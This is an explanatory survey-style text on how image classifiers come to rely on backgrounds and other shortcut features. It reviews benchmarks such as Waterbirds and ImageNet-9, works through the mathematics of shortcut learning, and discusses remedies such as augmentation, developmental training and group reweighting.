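A classifier's answer can also depend on what surrounds the object. When researchers paste objects onto backgrounds from random classes, networks trained on ImageNet score 6 to 14 percentage points lower than with backgrounds from the object's own class. CLIP and similar encoders also lose accuracy on unsuitable backgrounds. The share of a classifier's ordinary mistakes that come from the background is harder to determine, because a new background usually comes with other changes, such as a different camera or pose, or a smaller animal.

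### The same species at new sites

In 2018, Beery and colleagues made an early measurement using camera traps. Biologists fix these cameras in one place, and heat or movement triggers them, so no photographer chooses the scene and the background hardly changes between pictures. The team took 57,868 images from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a CNN on ten of the sites, tested it on nine others, and used the last to choose between versions of the network. They also held back the pictures taken at the training sites on odd-numbered days, to test the network on new pictures from familiar places.

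The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, leaving out pictures without an animal.

| | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Picture cropped to a box around the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Each site had its own mix of species, so the background helped predict the animal at familiar sites but was useless or misleading at new ones.

But the results on cropped pictures suggest that the wider scene was not the only problem. Cropping more than halved the error rate at both familiar and new sites, yet the rate at new sites was still 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones. Some ground and bushes remain inside the crop, and the sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The experiment shows how badly a classifier can do in a new place, but it can't separate the effect of the background from the effects of other differences between sites.

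### Cutting the object out of the picture

To isolate the background's effect, one has to change the background and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs from nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. They formed these classes by grouping ImageNet categories that share an ancestor in WordNet, and used 450 test images per class.

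Many ImageNet photographs come with a box marking the object's position. To make a background-only picture, the researchers took the largest strip outside the box and repeated it until it covered the object. They avoided software that fills gaps with invented content because it might have learned, for example, that the missing part of a flower picture is usually an insect.

To make the mixed pictures, the researchers cut out the object with a program called GrabCut and pasted it onto a tiled background from another photograph. That background came from the same class as the object in the version called Mixed-Same, and from a randomly chosen class in Mixed-Rand.

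They tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on its pictures of the nine classes. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group, in per cent.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91.0–96.8 | 86.7–97.6 |
| Background only | 11.9–20.7 | 41.5–45.7 |
| Mixed-Same | 69.7–85.4 | 76.2–91.0 |
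| Mixed-Rand | 56.1–77.6 | 54.2–78.0 |
| Background gap (Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand) | 6.0–13.6 | 12.6–22.0 |

Networks trained on whole photographs from nine classes named the missing object in more than 40 per cent of pictures where it had been covered and only the background remained. Guessing would get 11 per cent right. A little of this accuracy comes from the size of the covered area, which indicates how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against black got about 23 per cent right on the same kind of picture.

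The background gap uses Mixed-Same as its baseline because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. The cut-outs have rough edges and carry traces of their old surroundings. One of the ImageNet-trained networks scored 96.2 per cent on the original photographs, 82.3 on Mixed-Same and 76.3 on Mixed-Rand. Of the roughly 20 points lost between the originals and Mixed-Rand, about 14 are lost even when the new background belongs to the right class, so only the other 6 depend on the background's class.

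For the same reason, one of the paper's best-known figures is probably too high. Xiao and colleagues write that networks need the background to classify about 35 per cent of the images correctly. They counted images that a network got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand. Some of those errors must come from the pasting, and others occur because the new background suggests the wrong class, not because the right background is missing.

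They also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. A single background from an insect photograph made the network classify up to 52 per cent of objects from other classes as insects. A random background misleads the network far less often.

Among ImageNet-trained networks, the more accurate ones were better at guessing from the background alone, but their background gap tended to be smaller. They evidently made better use of everything in the picture, especially the object. It is less clear why training on all of ImageNet leaves a smaller gap than training on nine classes. Narrower categories might help by forcing a network to look at the object, since different breeds of dog appear on the same sofas. Training on the same pictures with 144 narrow labels instead of nine broad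 ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Adding more pictures of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

### How a good average hides a bad group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds test in 2020. It reveals failures on unusual backgrounds that a good average accuracy can hide. It has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and two kinds of background, water and land, which gives four groups. In the standard training set, 95 per cent of the birds are on the background that matches their class.

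Suppose a collection of 1,000 pictures has the same 95 per cent match and equal numbers of the two kinds of bird. (The equal numbers and the scores are invented.)

| Group | Pictures | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The classifier gets 965 pictures right, an average accuracy of 96.5 per cent. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in the last column, is 40 per cent. A classifier that used only the background would average 95 per cent, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. If all four groups were the same size, the first classifier's average would drop to about 74 per cent and the second's to 50.

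Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP with ordinary training on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 93.5 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 54.4 per cent. This average must weight the groups unequally, because with equal weights it could not exceed 88.6 per cent, even if accuracy in the other three groups were perfect.

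In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) used a balanced test set and varied the training set instead. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features. The figures are percentages.

| Encoder and share of matching backgrounds in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 95% | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| CLIP, 100% | 62.4 | 24.5 |
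| SigLIP 2, 95% | 83.6 | 67.4 |
| SigLIP 2, 100% | 63.2 | 21.9 |

With two classes, guessing gives 50 per cent in every group. A score of 24.5 per cent therefore means the background misled the classifier in most pictures of that group. The few exceptions in the 95 per cent version made a large difference. When the training pictures contain no exceptions, the labels don't determine whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or to the water.

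To measure worst-group accuracy, someone has to choose the groups in advance and label every test picture by group. A classifier that scores well on Waterbirds may still fail on another combination that nobody thought to test.

### Unusual backgrounds or similar animals?

Waterbirds consists of artificial composites. CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses natural photographs. It divides each of its 45 animal classes into an "easy" set with a common background, such as polar bears on ice, and a "hard" set with an uncommon one, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP is less accurate on the hard sets, which suggests that it depends on the usual background.

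Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute this. They argue that photographs of the same species in two settings also differ in pose, viewpoint and size, and that many errors are confusions between similar animals. In one of their examples, CLIP mistook a jaguar for a cheetah based on the animal rather than the scenery. A correct answer can also depend on the background, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird of mountain streams, by the water around it.

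To count such cases, they needed to know which part of a picture an answer depended on. They sorted the patches of each image into a few clusters with similar vectors. For each cluster in turn, they stopped CLIP from using its patches and measured how far the match between the image and the class name fell. If *s* is the cosine similarity (the closeness in direction) of the image and text vectors, and *s*ₖ the similarity without cluster *k*, then the importance of the cluster is

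Δ*s*ₖ = *s* − *s*ₖ.

An error counted as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the object. For the remaining errors, a language model judged whether the predicted and true classes look alike.

CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2 per cent of the mistakes in the easy set and 7.3 per cent in the hard set, or about 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of all photographs in each set. By this count, the background accounts for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the sets. Confusions between similar classes made up about 60 per cent of all errors.

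This is a good reason not to treat the whole drop in accuracy as reliance on the background, but the method probably undercounts that reliance. Suppose the spots and face of a jaguar fit "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, and dry grass in the background makes the classifier choose "cheetah". Most of the evidence for "cheetah" still comes from the animal, so the method would record a confusion between similar animals, even though a different background would have changed the answer.

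In a related approach, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one patch at a time and divide the average effect of the patches outside the object's box by the average effect of those inside. A ratio above 1 means that the average patch outside the box matters more than the average patch inside it. They found that networks of the same design can depend on the object's surroundings to very different degrees when trained differently. The method should work well for a watermark or a small object near the main one. It may miss a lawn, because the network loses little when one of many similar patches of grass is removed.

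Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. Then they changed the size, viewpoint or orientation of the objects, which brought the total to 396,000 images.

In COVAR, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points when only the background was changed. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. As with ImageNet-9, part of the average drop may come from the editing itself, because COVAR compares edited pictures with unedited ones. Background-driven errors rose to 15.6 per cent of all mistakes, a larger share than in CounterAnimal.

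Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors linked to the background for most of the 18 CLIP-type encoders, to between 28 and 51 per cent. Large encoders were affected too. The increase makes sense because a small object covers fewer patches and offers less detail, while the scenery takes up more of the picture. A background test that uses only large, centred objects will therefore understate the problem for wildlife cameras or aerial photographs.

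### How encoders combine an object with its scene

Zaazou and Thomas suggest that the background has such influence in CLIP and SigLIP 2 because the encoders come close to adding the object and the scene together. They pasted objects onto unrelated scenes to make 300,000 composites. For each one they compared the encoder's vector for the composite, *v*ₐᵦ, with the sum of its vectors for the object alone, *v*ₐ, and the scene alone, *v*ᵦ:

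*S* = cos(*v*ₐᵦ, *v*ₐ + *v*ᵦ).

*S* is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. Among transformers of the same size, *S* averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 for a network trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2.

The difference between the encoders fits the explanation, but *S* does not measure how much of each vector comes from the background. An encoder that ignored the scene entirely would give the composite the same vector as the object, and *S* would still be 0.71 if the object and scene vectors were at right angles. *S* can also be high because an encoder gives all natural images fairly similar vectors.

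If an encoder's vector for an image is the sum of a bird part and a background part, averaging its vectors for one bird on many random backgrounds should leave the bird part plus an average background that is the same for every class. Zaazou and Thomas used this average as a target and retrained the encoder until the bird's vector stayed close to it on any background. When every training image showed a bird on its matching background, a classifier trained on the retrained CLIP's features had a worst-group accuracy of 91.8 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent for the original CLIP.

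Much of that gain came from the pictures and not from the averaging. When they gave CLIP the same composites with ordinary class labels, worst-group accuracy reached 71.4 per cent. The method also helped on natural photographs. SigLIP 2, telling bramblings from bulbuls in CounterAnimal by their names alone, improved from 36.3 to 56.7 per cent in its worst group. That is a clear gain, but in a choice between two birds it is still not much better than guessing. The retrained encoders also become worse at recognising scenes, which matters if the same encoder has to describe a whole picture. (The section "Why does training favour surface features?" covers other ways to reduce reliance.)

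### Objects that are not there

Vision-language models may also report an object because that kind of scene usually contains one. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* tests this by asking models whether a named object is in a picture. The test set has four groups, depending on whether the object is present and whether the picture contains things that usually appear with it.

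| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 54.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 62.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 59.8 | 47.5 |

Random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time in every group. A model without special training wrongly detected the object in 56 to 65 per cent of pictures that showed its usual surroundings but not the object itself. The rate was just as high, at 65 per cent, where software had replaced the object with plausible scenery as where the researchers had only masked it, which could have left a recognisable silhouette.

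The researchers chose these pictures to provoke errors, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday performance. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. Still, the newest of the three had almost the same worst-group accuracy as Qwen3-VL, so a newer model was not clearly safer.

All these tests start from a suspected association. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for associations that nobody has specified. They give an encoder such as CLIP a search word and a collection of pictures, and let it rank the pictures by how well they match. A second model writes a caption for every picture. If *p*ₜₒₚ(*e*) is the share of top-ranked pictures whose captions mention the thing *e*, and *p*ₐₗₗ(*e*) its share in the whole collection, then

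Δ(*e*) = *p*ₜₒₚ(*e*) − *p*ₐₗₗ(*e*)

shows how strongly the encoder favours pictures with *e*. For the search word "person" in a collection of faces, one encoder (AIMv2) ranked smiling people higher, and "smiling" was 12 points more common at the top than overall.

Parent and colleagues also tried the method on Waterbirds, where it produced the words "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest". This result is less impressive because it shows only that the captions often mention the background, as one would expect for pictures of birds on water and in forests. It doesn't show that the encoder uses the background to identify the birds.

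### How unusual does a background have to be?

Most of these tests compare suitable backgrounds with unsuitable ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested the cases in between. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with inpainting software under human supervision, and inserted other objects. Each background is assigned the class of the object removed from it, so the distance between an object and a background is the distance between two object classes.

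They took that distance from the final layers of ten trained classifiers. If *u*ᵢ is the list of weights for class *i*, the distance between two classes is

*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ),

which they rescaled and averaged over the ten classifiers. Classes that respond to similar features have a small distance.

Accuracy declined steadily as the distance grew in all 35 networks the researchers tested, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP. It fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. All the pictures in this comparison are composites, so damage from the editing can't easily explain the decline. The decline also remained when the researchers accounted for the object's size, its position and visible seams.

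The average combines two opposite effects. For most backgrounds, accuracy was lower the less the background suited the object, but for some it was higher. Natural scenes mainly produced the first effect, while streets, rooms and other human surroundings more often produced the second. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

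The decline also depends on how one measures distance, and the curve looked quite different with distances from the WordNet tree. Closeness in a classifier's weights partly reflects similar backgrounds, since fish and coral, for example, can share features of blue water. The finding may therefore mean that a new background does less harm if the object often appears against similar ones, however far apart the two classes are in WordNet.

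Some errors may come from how a network combines evidence from across the picture. One vision transformer gave some wrong answers even when many patches of the picture pointed to the right object. Using the patch evidence to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though this was measured on the same pictures used to develop the method. But most of the decline in accuracy came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the right object.

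### When it is right to use the background

People also use context, and Xiao and colleagues note that it may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. How much weight it deserves depends on how clear the object is. Suppose that among pictures taken at the seaside, boats outnumber cows by 20 to 1. A clear view of a horned head might be 10,000 times as likely if the object is a cow than if it is a boat, which makes the odds 500 to 1 in favour of a cow. If fog leaves only a dark shape that is twice as likely to appear if the object is a cow, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of a boat. Both answers use the background sensibly, but answering "boat" for the clear cow would be an error.

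The calculation also assumes that boats outnumber cows by 20 to 1 where the classifier will be used. The network in the camera-trap study went wrong because it relied on a similar assumption. The mix of species it had seen at a familiar site was still a fair guide there, but not at a new site. A classifier for a single site can use the background if rare animals there don't matter much. If the camera is there to record a rare animal, worst-group accuracy is the better measure even at a familiar site.

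Ignoring the background can also lower accuracy. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Some of that drop must come from the odd appearance of the pictures, but some probably comes from losing useful context. Context alone is not enough, though, when the question is whether a particular object is present. A kitchen makes a kettle more likely, but a "yes" without any sign of a kettle is a guess presented as an observation.

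Some kinds of context remain useful in new places. A camera trap often takes several pictures in a row, and biologists who can't identify an animal in one picture look at an easier one from the same series. Beery and colleagues did something similar by using their classifier's most confident answer for each series. This reduced the error rate from 19.1 to 17.7 per cent at familiar sites and from 41.0 to 34.5 per cent at new ones.

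## Why does training favour surface features?

Training changes a network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and learning the colour of a background often lowers it faster than learning the shape of a bird. A network can therefore come to depend on background colour, the less reliable feature, before it has learned much about shape. Whether more training corrects this depends largely on the training photographs, especially how many show the two features in conflict.

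### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the image. A bird's beak may be more predictive than the water behind it but less available, because the water covers most of the picture and has a uniform colour.

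Researchers used artificial data to vary how well a feature predicts the label separately from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated the data from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature whose sign matched the label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut whose sign matched it no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through random layers that a network would have to undo.

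Since the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. Small networks often relied on it too much, for example when the shortcut was right only 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as large as the core feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the shortcut.

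The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even if that shape's colour predicted the label less well. On Waterbirds, the network was much more sensitive to the background than its power to predict the label justified. Enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. A background's area and colour therefore help make it available.

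### One step of training

A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The true feature *x*₁ always equals *y*. The shortcut *x*₂ equals 5*y* in 90 per cent of the images and −5*y* in the rest. The model computes a score

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and answers with the sign of *s*. Its loss on an image is log(1 + exp(−*ys*)), which is the cross-entropy for two classes. This is logistic regression, a network with no hidden layers.

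A gradient step of size *r* adds to each weight *r* times the average of *q* · *y* · *x*, where *q* is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so *q* is 0.5 for every image, and the first step gives

*w*₁ = *r* × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5*r*

*w*₂ = *r* × 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5) = 2*r*.

The true feature contributes 0.5*r* × 1 = 0.5*r* to the score, and the shortcut contributes 2*r* × 5 = 10*r*, which is 20 times as much. When the two disagree, the score for the correct label is 0.5*r* − 10*r* = −9.5*r*, so the model misclassifies every such example, whatever the step size.

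The shortcut's size affects the score twice, because it enlarges the weight during training and then multiplies that weight in the score. If both features had size 1, the shortcut would contribute 0.8 times as much as the true feature, and the model would classify every image correctly after one step.

### What longer training can correct

After the first step, images pull the shortcut's weight in opposite directions. Those in which the features agree increase it and the conflicts reduce it. If *q*ₐ is the probability of the wrong label when the features agree and *q*꜀ the probability when they conflict, the next step changes *w*₂ by

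5*r* × (0.9*q*ₐ − 0.1*q*꜀).

The conflicting images are outnumbered nine to one, so they outweigh the others only once the model is more than nine times as wrong on them. The true feature's weight increases at every step because that feature is right on every image. With a step size of 0.1, the contributions to the score change roughly as follows.

| Steps | True feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
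| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 8.7 | 1.1 |

For about a hundred steps, the model misclassifies every example where the shortcut conflicts with the true feature, and after that it classifies them all correctly. But the shortcut never disappears from the score. After 100,000 steps it still contributes an eighth as much as the true feature, so a shortcut ten times its usual size would mislead the model.

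If the shortcut never conflicts with the label, the correction never starts. When *x*₂ equals 5*y* in every image, each step adds five times as much to *w*₂ as to *w*₁, so the shortcut contributes 25 times as much as the true feature throughout training. The loss still approaches zero, and nothing in the data favours one feature over the other.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed the same kind of model in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They proved that when the shortcut is wrong for some training examples, its share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. It shrinks more slowly the more often the shortcut is right.

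They also looked for the effect in real networks. They made two copies of each picture, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that conflicted with it, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The duplicates add no new information, so a rule that fits the balanced set fits the larger one equally well. Yet networks trained on the larger set relied more on the spurious feature, both with handwritten digits and with small photographs.

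### Memorising the exceptions

Conflicts are necessary for the correction, but they may not be enough. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on almost the same problem. The true feature was always right, the shortcut was ten times as large and right 90 per cent of the time, and another 298 features were noise. The model classified all 1,000 training images correctly, but it scored less than 40 per cent on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10 per cent of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, its test score was still below 50 per cent.

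The noise made the difference because the model could use it to memorise the training images that contained a conflict. There were about 100 of these, and every image had 298 random numbers attached. Once the model had memorised these 100 images, their loss was close to zero and they stopped reducing the weight on the shortcut. New images with a conflict had different noise, and the model got most of them wrong. Real photographs also contain many details that identify a single picture, such as an odd branch or a date stamp.

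This also helps to explain an apparent contradiction. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found almost no bias towards available features in linear models, but adding one non-linear hidden layer produced a bias. They proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. The worked example is linear and starts with a strong bias, but that bias fades with training. The data of Hermann and colleagues also had no noise features that a model could use to memorise exceptions, whereas the data of Puli and colleagues had hundreds.

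Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the score for the correct label grows, so it rewards very high scores on the easy images. Their alternative losses rise again once the score passes a threshold, which encourages similar scores on all images. In the worked example, an equal score on agreeing and conflicting images requires *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ = *w*₁ − 5*w*₂, so *w*₂ = 0. They report that this reduces shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without shortcut labels in training. But the argument assumes a true feature that is always right, and if the training data had no conflicting images, equal scores would not rule out the shortcut.

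### Simple rules and the amount of data

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than its size. Training tends to find simple rules even when more complex ones would do as well or better, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Scrambling all 249 complex features did not affect the network's performance, but scrambling the simple one reduced its performance to the level of guessing.

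Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial images because "features" are easier to define in them. Shape and texture are harder to separate in ordinary photographs, and neither predicts the class perfectly, so the bias need not be as extreme.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect simplicity to the number of training images. They treat learning as writing the shortest possible message that lets someone who already has the images recover all their labels. The message must describe the rule and then supply the information the rule leaves out, so for *N* images its length is

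length of the rule + *N* × average correction per image.

Suppose a rule based on the colour of water is right 90 per cent of the time, and a rule based on a bird's shape is always right but takes 1,000 bits more to describe (an invented figure). Correcting the colour rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per image, so the shape rule gives the shorter total message above about 2,100 images. If the colour rule is right 99 per cent of the time, the corrections take only 0.08 bits per image, and the threshold rises to about 12,400 images. The amount of data needed therefore increases greatly when images with misleading backgrounds are rare.

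By the same logic, more data can also do harm. A very large collection can make it worthwhile for a network to learn complicated clues to where each picture was taken, which help at the sites in the collection but fail at new ones. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on digits with added colours and watermarks changed their preferred features in the order the theory predicts. For natural photographs, nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a shape, so the theory cannot yet predict how many pictures of birds would be enough.

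### Cropping, colour and the demands of ImageNet

Networks may prefer texture because it is inherently easier for them to learn, or because ordinary training on ImageNet makes it more useful than shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by training networks directly on images with conflicting cues. One network had to name the shape and another the texture. Some images showed a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter, with both tasks equally solvable. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter. Shape is therefore not especially hard for a CNN to learn.

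The standard procedure for training on ImageNet cuts a random piece out of each photograph, covering 8 to 100 per cent of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small piece of a cat shows plenty of fur but may contain none of its outline, so cropping makes global shape less predictive. When the researchers always used the centre of the picture instead, the shape bias of four CNNs rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their ImageNet accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points.

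Changing the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. Random changes to colour, blur and noise make surface detail less reliable but leave the outline mostly intact. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. All figures are percentages for ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape bias | Names the shape | Names the texture | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
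| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + changes to more of the images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

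These scores come from the flawed hybrid images, but the networks named the shape more than three times as often by the end (third column), so they did not merely get worse at texture. The sketch results in the last column are less encouraging, because colour distortion alone brought most of the improvement. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points, but accuracy on sketches hardly moved and accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost 5 points.

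Changing the training objective had less effect than the full set of alterations to the images. ResNet-50s that learned without class labels, for instance by predicting a picture's rotation, had shape biases between 14.4 and 37.0 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels. SimCLR, which learns to match differently altered versions of the same picture, had the highest figure. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's result better than its objective does.

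Architecture also mattered less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention left shape bias almost unchanged, at 20.2 per cent compared with 23.2. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7, a spread too wide to call design irrelevant. Cropping alone also changed shape bias less than the choice of objective could. The evidence that the training images are the main cause comes from combining all the changes to them, since only this combination produced a network that classified by shape more often than by texture.

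Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also suspected the labels, given ImageNet's many dog breeds. (The section "What changes when a network learns broad categories as well as narrow ones?" looks at training with superclasses as a remedy.)

### Starting with poor eyesight

Newborn babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, while a network gets sharp photographs from the start of training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated human visual development from birth to age 25 in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. In one version, each pass through the training images stood for two months of life. Early images were blurred and nearly grey, and a filter removed their weakest spatial frequencies, which often carry fine texture. All three restrictions then eased in line with measurements of children's eyesight.

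A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million photographs from 565 everyday categories had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The mildest version of the programme raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0 per cent. The most shape-oriented version reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range, but a bias this high generally meant losing some accuracy.

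In further experiments, they tested the restrictions separately. Limited contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while blur alone gave only 0.41. When they applied the same restrictions in random order, the network chose by shape less often, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. This fits the worked example, in which the features that grow first keep their influence for a long time.

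Shape bias can rise without better recognition of whole objects, as the visual anagrams showed for stylised training, so Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which the elements of a scene form a large shape. Their most shape-oriented network found the shape in 36.2 per cent of the pictures, compared with 8.7 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50, 14.3 for one with stylised training and 21.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large commercial model of the time. This is good evidence that the network does combine distant parts differently, though it still missed almost two thirds of the shapes. The mildest version, which had lost no accuracy, found only 16.4 per cent.

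The method needs no information about which features are shortcuts, but it requires training from scratch. It also doesn't specifically address associations that are visible at low resolution. For example, a blue background behind a bird is still visible after blurring, and its full colour returns as training goes on.

Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, found more benefit from blur than Lu and colleagues did. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on degraded pictures and compared the networks with people who watched images slowly become clearer. Training with blur improved recognition of both blurred and noisy pictures, whereas blur alone hardly helped against noise in the developmental experiments, possibly because the developmental blur fades during training. Strong degradation also worked much better than mild degradation. Parde and colleagues measured tolerance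 of poor images, not shape bias, so their results do not contradict the finding that contrast matters more for shape.

### Learning from an event camera

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel and no colour, so it responds strongly to moving edges. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used such recordings to train a classifier for colour photographs through a technique called distillation. The "teacher" was a ResNet-34 trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. A second ResNet-34, the "student", was trained on the original photographs and their labels, with a loss that also penalised any difference between the student's class probabilities and the teacher's for the same picture.

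The student's shape bias rose from 0.212 to 0.375. Its accuracy on greyscale pictures was 64.6 per cent, against 62.4 for a network trained without a teacher, and it also did better on sketches and with high-frequency noise. Cutting images into tiles and shuffling them reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary network's. Because this tests what a network relies on and not only what it prefers, the result supports the claim that the student made more use of spatial arrangement.

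Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent, and a more modern training procedure did not close the gap. The method also requires an event recording matched to every training photograph, which few collections have. A teacher trained on computer-drawn edges, which need no special camera, produced similar gains on sketches and altered colours. However, it raised shape bias only to 0.270 and made the student more sensitive to high-frequency noise. Backgrounds such as reeds and waves also have edges, so learning from edges does not specifically discourage a network from using the background.

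### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

If someone knows what the shortcut is, they can count images with rare combinations of shortcut and label more heavily. Suppose the conflicting tenth of the images in the worked example counts as much in total as the other nine tenths. The weighted average of *y* · *x*₂ is then zero, so the first step leaves *w*₂ at zero. Every later step does too, and only the true feature's weight grows.

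On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used the same information to train networks on the highest group loss instead of the average loss. These methods need bird and background labels for every training picture, and at least some pictures of each combination. If the bird and background conflict in 5 per cent of the pictures, each of these must count 19 times as much as each of the others to give the two sets equal weight. That makes the network more likely to memorise them, after which their loss is close to zero and a larger weight has little effect. Reweighting therefore works best when strong regularisation, early stopping or a similar measure prevents memorisation.

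Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a less demanding method in *Last Layer Re-training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The engineer first trains the network in the ordinary way, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a smaller set in which the groups are balanced. Only this smaller set needs background labels.

The method works only if the frozen layers have recorded the true feature, even though the original final layer gave it too little weight. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found some support for this with their hybrid images. A new linear classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of a texture-biased ResNet-50 identified the correct shape in 66.2 per cent of cases and the correct texture in 80.9 per cent. Accuracy for shape was lower after the next step, in which the network averages over all positions. The final layer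 receives only these averages, so retraining it cannot recover information lost in the averaging.

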